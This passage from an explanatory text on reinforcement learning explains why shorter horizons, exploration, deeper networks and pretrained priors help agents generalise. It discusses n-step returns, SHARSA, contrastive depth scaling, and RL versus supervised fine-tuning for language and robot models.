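Park and colleagues also tried other ways to improve SAC+BC. They tried networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times as many as before, as well as transformers, different learning rates, larger batches and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped on some tasks, but in general none was as effective as shortening the horizon.

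### Why long horizons waste data

An n-step return adds up the next n recorded rewards and bootstraps only from the state after them. To see why this helps, the researchers built a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that used 64-step returns, each trained on data that covered the lock evenly.

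The two versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the values from one-step learning were much further from the truth, and their errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. An n-step return accumulates less error because it replaces most of the estimates with recorded rewards. If every fitted value is 0.1 higher than its target, the one-step errors add up to about 410 over 4,096 states, while 64-step returns bootstrap only 64 times and their errors add up to 6.4.

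The disadvantage is that those rewards depend on what the recorded agent did next. Suppose one walk in the ring maze goes east from a3 to b3 and then turns back to a3, while another walk reaches the goal from b3 in one step. The one-step target for going east from a3 is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.90, which is correct. The two-step target is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (−1.90) = −3.44, which is too low because it includes the effect of turning back after a good first move.

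In a low-quality region, long returns contain many such detours. Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour over short segments. Their scripts roughly satisfy this assumption, since the humanoid's noisy expert controller heads for one random position after another. The tests therefore don't show how well n-step returns would work where all the recorded actions are poor.

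SHARSA, the method the paper introduces, also shortens the policy's horizon. A high-level policy imitates the dataset by proposing waypoints 25 or 50 steps ahead. At test time it proposes 32 waypoints, and a value function trained with n-step returns is used to pick the best. A low-level policy imitates the actions that led to such waypoints. Double SHARSA also draws 32 candidate actions and picks among them.

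Choosing from many proposals helps when the high-level policy only occasionally proposes a good waypoint. If 5% of proposals are good, the chance that at least one of 32 is good is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. If only 0.1% are good, the chance is 3%, and if the policy has never learned to propose the right waypoint, more proposals won't help.

The two ways of shortening the horizon help on different tasks. With eight cubes, n-step returns alone had no success, while hierarchical cloning reached 26% without any value function. In the humanoid maze, SAC+BC with n-step returns beat both versions of SHARSA, although its policy is flat. These results support shorter horizons more clearly than they support hierarchy.

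These results also limit Jang's claim. Even with a billion transitions, plain cloning of the goal-labelled data scored zero on both puzzles and on the cubes. Splitting the same supervised problem into two levels beat every flat method on the cubes, but not on the puzzles. Supervised learning can make use of a billion transitions, but the researchers still had to choose what it should predict.

More data made a large difference when the method could use them. SHARSA went from zero to 95% on the 20-button puzzle when the dataset grew from one million to 10 million transitions. With one million, IQL and SAC+BC did better than SHARSA. The researchers had tuned every method on the largest datasets, which may partly explain that reversal, but the advantage of shorter horizons does not necessarily carry over to small datasets.

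Performance did not always keep rising with more data. With eight cubes, SHARSA's performance fell from 36% at 100 million transitions to 21% at a billion. Too little training may be one cause of this drop, because every method trained for five million updates of 1,024 examples and so used each transition about 51 times with the smaller dataset but only about five times with the larger one.

More data from the same source mainly helps when good actions appear in the data but too rarely. If the recorded agent never goes east from b3, a thousand times as much of its data still contains no example of that move.

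### Data from somewhere else

Filling that kind of gap requires changing how the agent collects data. An online agent usually gets most of its data from the states its current policy visits. In the ring maze, an agent that always starts in a1 and soon learns the route through a3 is unlikely to enter c2 often, even though a later task might start there.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent should keep exploring to prepare for unseen tasks, even when exploration no longer improves its training score. Their agent trains several value estimators and favours actions on which the estimators disagree, since disagreement suggests a lack of data. This improved results on unseen Procgen levels.

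Max Weltevrede and colleagues take a simpler approach in *Explore-Go* (2024). The agent begins each episode by purely exploring for a random number of steps, then starts pursuing its reward from wherever it ends up. This gives the agent many more starting states without new environments. In the ring maze, exploration would sometimes leave the agent in c1 or c2, so it would also learn the route up the right side. The researchers report better generalisation with several learning algorithms, including to starting states that the agent could not have reached in training.

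Exploration helps in the states it can reach by giving the agent data about them. It helps indirectly in unreachable states, because an agent that has to handle more varied situations has less opportunity to rely on accidental features of a few routes. Varied data thus bias the agent against policies that depend on such features, much as augmentation does, but the data come from real experience and require no assumption about symmetry.

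Exploration can supply missing states and actions, and more examples of rare good ones. But it takes time and sometimes damages equipment, and it isn't an option for someone who has only a fixed dataset, such as records of hospital treatments. When a dataset is still being prepared, it helps to record varied behaviour, even if some of it is poor, because this covers more states and actions.

### Deeper and wider networks

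Agents that learn from states instead of images usually have networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained online agents with up to 1,024 layers. The agents learned to reach goals through contrastive learning, with no demonstrations or shaped rewards. The scores below are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

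| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant in a maze with a detour (U4) | 11 | 286 |
| Ant in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid without a maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Adding layers often improved performance in jumps. The humanoid with a four-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while the one with a 16-layer network walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, performance continued to improve up to 1,024 layers. Deeper networks also took longer to train. Going from four to 64 layers raised the training time for the humanoid without a maze from 1.5 hours to 11.

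Widening the networks also helped, but less than deepening them. In three environments, an eight-layer network with 256 units per layer beat four-layer networks of every width tested, up to 2,048 units. Adding depth also takes fewer parameters, because doubling the width of a dense layer roughly quadruples its weights, while doubling the number of layers only doubles them. A 32-layer network with 256 units per layer had about 2 million parameters, compared with 35 million for the four-layer network with 2,048.

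Wang and colleagues also trained an ant in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most three units apart, then tested it on more distant goals further round the bend. With a four-layer network, it reached only the nearest test goal, four units away. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the furthest goal. The doubling argument of Myers and colleagues gives reason to hope for this kind of generalisation, though here there was no quasimetric network to enforce the triangle inequality.

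The restriction applied to the goals the agent was given, but contrastive learning also treats states the agent reached later in an episode as goals, so some longer trips may still have entered its training. The value estimates still support the same conclusion. In another maze, the four-layer network's estimates seemed to follow straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network's estimates followed the passage.

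A deeper network might do better because it represents values better or because it collects better data. To separate these effects, researchers had one agent collect all the experience while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that experience. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow and explored poorly, both learners did about equally badly.

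Extra network depth helps a learner combine states and goals that never occurred together, provided the data include the states in between. It did not make up for experience that the collector failed to gather.

Greater depth mostly did not help in offline training. When contrastive networks grew from four to 64 layers, performance fell sharply on two of three OGBench datasets and rose slightly on the third. Goal-conditioned cloning did improve with depth on one dataset of short ant-maze trajectories. The experiment with recorded data shows that a deep learner can succeed without collecting its own data, so the offline failures must have another cause, possibly what the datasets contain or how the policy learns from them.

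### The biases that make large networks work

Large networks for agents contain several design choices that are themselves inductive biases. Each block of four layers in Wang and colleagues' networks has a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

If each of 64 plain layers shrank the signal by 10%, only about 0.1% would remain at the end. A residual connection gives the signal a path around the layers. It also makes small corrections to the input easy to learn, so training tends to favour functions that leave their input almost unchanged.

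Layer normalisation is another such choice. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the result doesn't depend on their overall scale. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Removing layer normalisation made the deep agents much worse, and so did replacing Swish, a smooth activation function, with the more common ReLU.

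*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design whose name is short for "simplicity bias", combines residual connections with normalisation of the inputs and layers, so that a network with more parameters still tends towards simple functions. Its developers used it to widen networks and gained little from making them deeper. Its successor, SimBaV2, rescales the weights to a fixed length after each update. When Wang and colleagues added this rescaling to their own 32-layer humanoid agent, the agent needed a quarter fewer steps to reach a score of 400.

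The training objective also matters. In the same environments, several algorithms that learn by bootstrapping gained nothing from more than four layers. Contrastive learning instead solves a classification problem: picking out the goal that came from the same trajectory as a given state and action. So in these experiments, scaling replaced assumptions about mazes and bodies with more general assumptions about how to train a network, which a designer can use without knowing which corners of a maze are alike.

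### A pretrained model as prior and coverage

A language model can start reinforcement learning with knowledge from a vast amount of text. We can describe it as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The next state is always the current text plus that token. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer passes a program's check and 0 otherwise.

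Pretraining provides a prior because it makes some continuations far more probable than others before the first reward. It also provides coverage, meaning that the model produces correct answers often enough to learn from them. Coverage matters because reinforcement learning usually trains on answers that the model samples itself. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy that chose uniformly at random would produce a particular 20-token answer with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so in practice it would never earn a reward. A pretrained model that succeeds once in 100 attempts already produces correct answers that training can reinforce.

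Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the usual pretraining loss is a poor guide to how well this later stage will work. What matters is whether the model gives good answers enough probability for a reasonable number of samples to include one. Suppose there are two equally common questions, each with one good answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good answer to question 1 | 100% | 8% |
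| Chance of the good answer to question 2 | 1% | 8% |
| Average loss (−log of the probability) | 2.30 | 2.53 |
| Questions solved with one attempt | 50.5% | 8% |
| Questions solved with 64 attempts | 74% | 99.5% |

Model A has the lower loss, but model B has better coverage. If a reference policy always gives the good answer, its probability of doing so is up to 100 times model A's and up to 12.5 times model B's. This maximum ratio is the language-model counterpart of the concentrability coefficient. Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, and can do so faster than it reduces the loss.

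### Can reinforcement go beyond the pretrained model?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems they solved within k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when k was large. They concluded that current training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

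One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition common in such tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore also required the reasoning to be correct. By that measure, the trained models kept an advantage at larger k.

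*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, challenges the conclusion more directly. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. The original may still have given those solutions a very small probability. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, and the original model gets each right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in ten billion attempts on average. If training on easier problems that reward each step separately raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time.

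That would reconcile the two findings. Reinforcement can strengthen pieces the model already produces and so make new combinations of them likely, which resembles stitching. But the training tasks have to reward the pieces. If they reward only the complete ten-step solution, the learner will in practice never receive a reward, and Yue and colleagues' pessimism is justified.

### Which solution the training prefers

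Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can start from the same pretrained model and still generalise differently. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rule, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse. The same pattern appeared in a navigation task. The models still needed some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that they produced answers in a usable format.

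*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation in terms of inductive bias. Suppose a task accepts two answers, and the original model gives one 20% of the time and the other 1%. Reinforcement learning samples the more common answer 20 times as often, so it mostly reinforces that one. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model to whichever answer its labels contain, even if that is the rarer one. Among solutions that earn the same reward, reinforcement on the model's own samples is therefore biased towards those close to the original model. The paper found that how far a model moved from the original, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier abilities it lost.

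Their explanation concerns what a model forgets, not how well it handles a new rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also attributes much of the gap in the card game to the supervised data. When the examples included more varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning generalised about as well as reinforcement learning. The contrast in the original study's title seems to depend partly on which examples the supervised model received.

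### Robots that take images and instructions

Vision-language-action models extend pretraining to robots. They turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on one such model, OpenVLA, in a simulated task of picking up objects and putting them down. It separately tested changes to the appearance of the scene, to the objects and instructions, and to physical conditions such as where the objects and the robot started.

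Reinforcement learning with PPO did better than supervised fine-tuning when the objects or instructions were new and when physical conditions changed, but the two did about equally well when appearance changed. We would most expect an advantage under changed physical conditions, because a robot that acts for itself gets into awkward positions and collects data on how to recover, which demonstrations of smooth, successful movements seldom contain. Both versions had the same knowledge of images and language from pretraining, so pretraining cannot account for the difference.

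The robot could collect those data because it had a simulator and a signal of success. Similarly, language models can generate as many answers as needed, and a program can check them. Someone with only a fixed set of robot recordings has neither a simulator nor a signal of success. A pretrained model can still help by treating an unfamiliar cup like the cups in its training images, which fills some gaps between similar states. It may also suggest an action missing from the recordings.

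Whether that action works depends on facts about the particular environment. Suppose the recordings of the ring maze leave out c2, and a model pretrained on thousands of other mazes receives a picture of this one. It might correctly infer that c2 leads north to the goal, because open cells in other mazes usually connect. But if a locked door that the picture doesn't show blocks the way, the same inference will lead the agent to the door. If the agent can't try the door during training, neither a larger model nor more training on the same recordings will reveal that it is locked.
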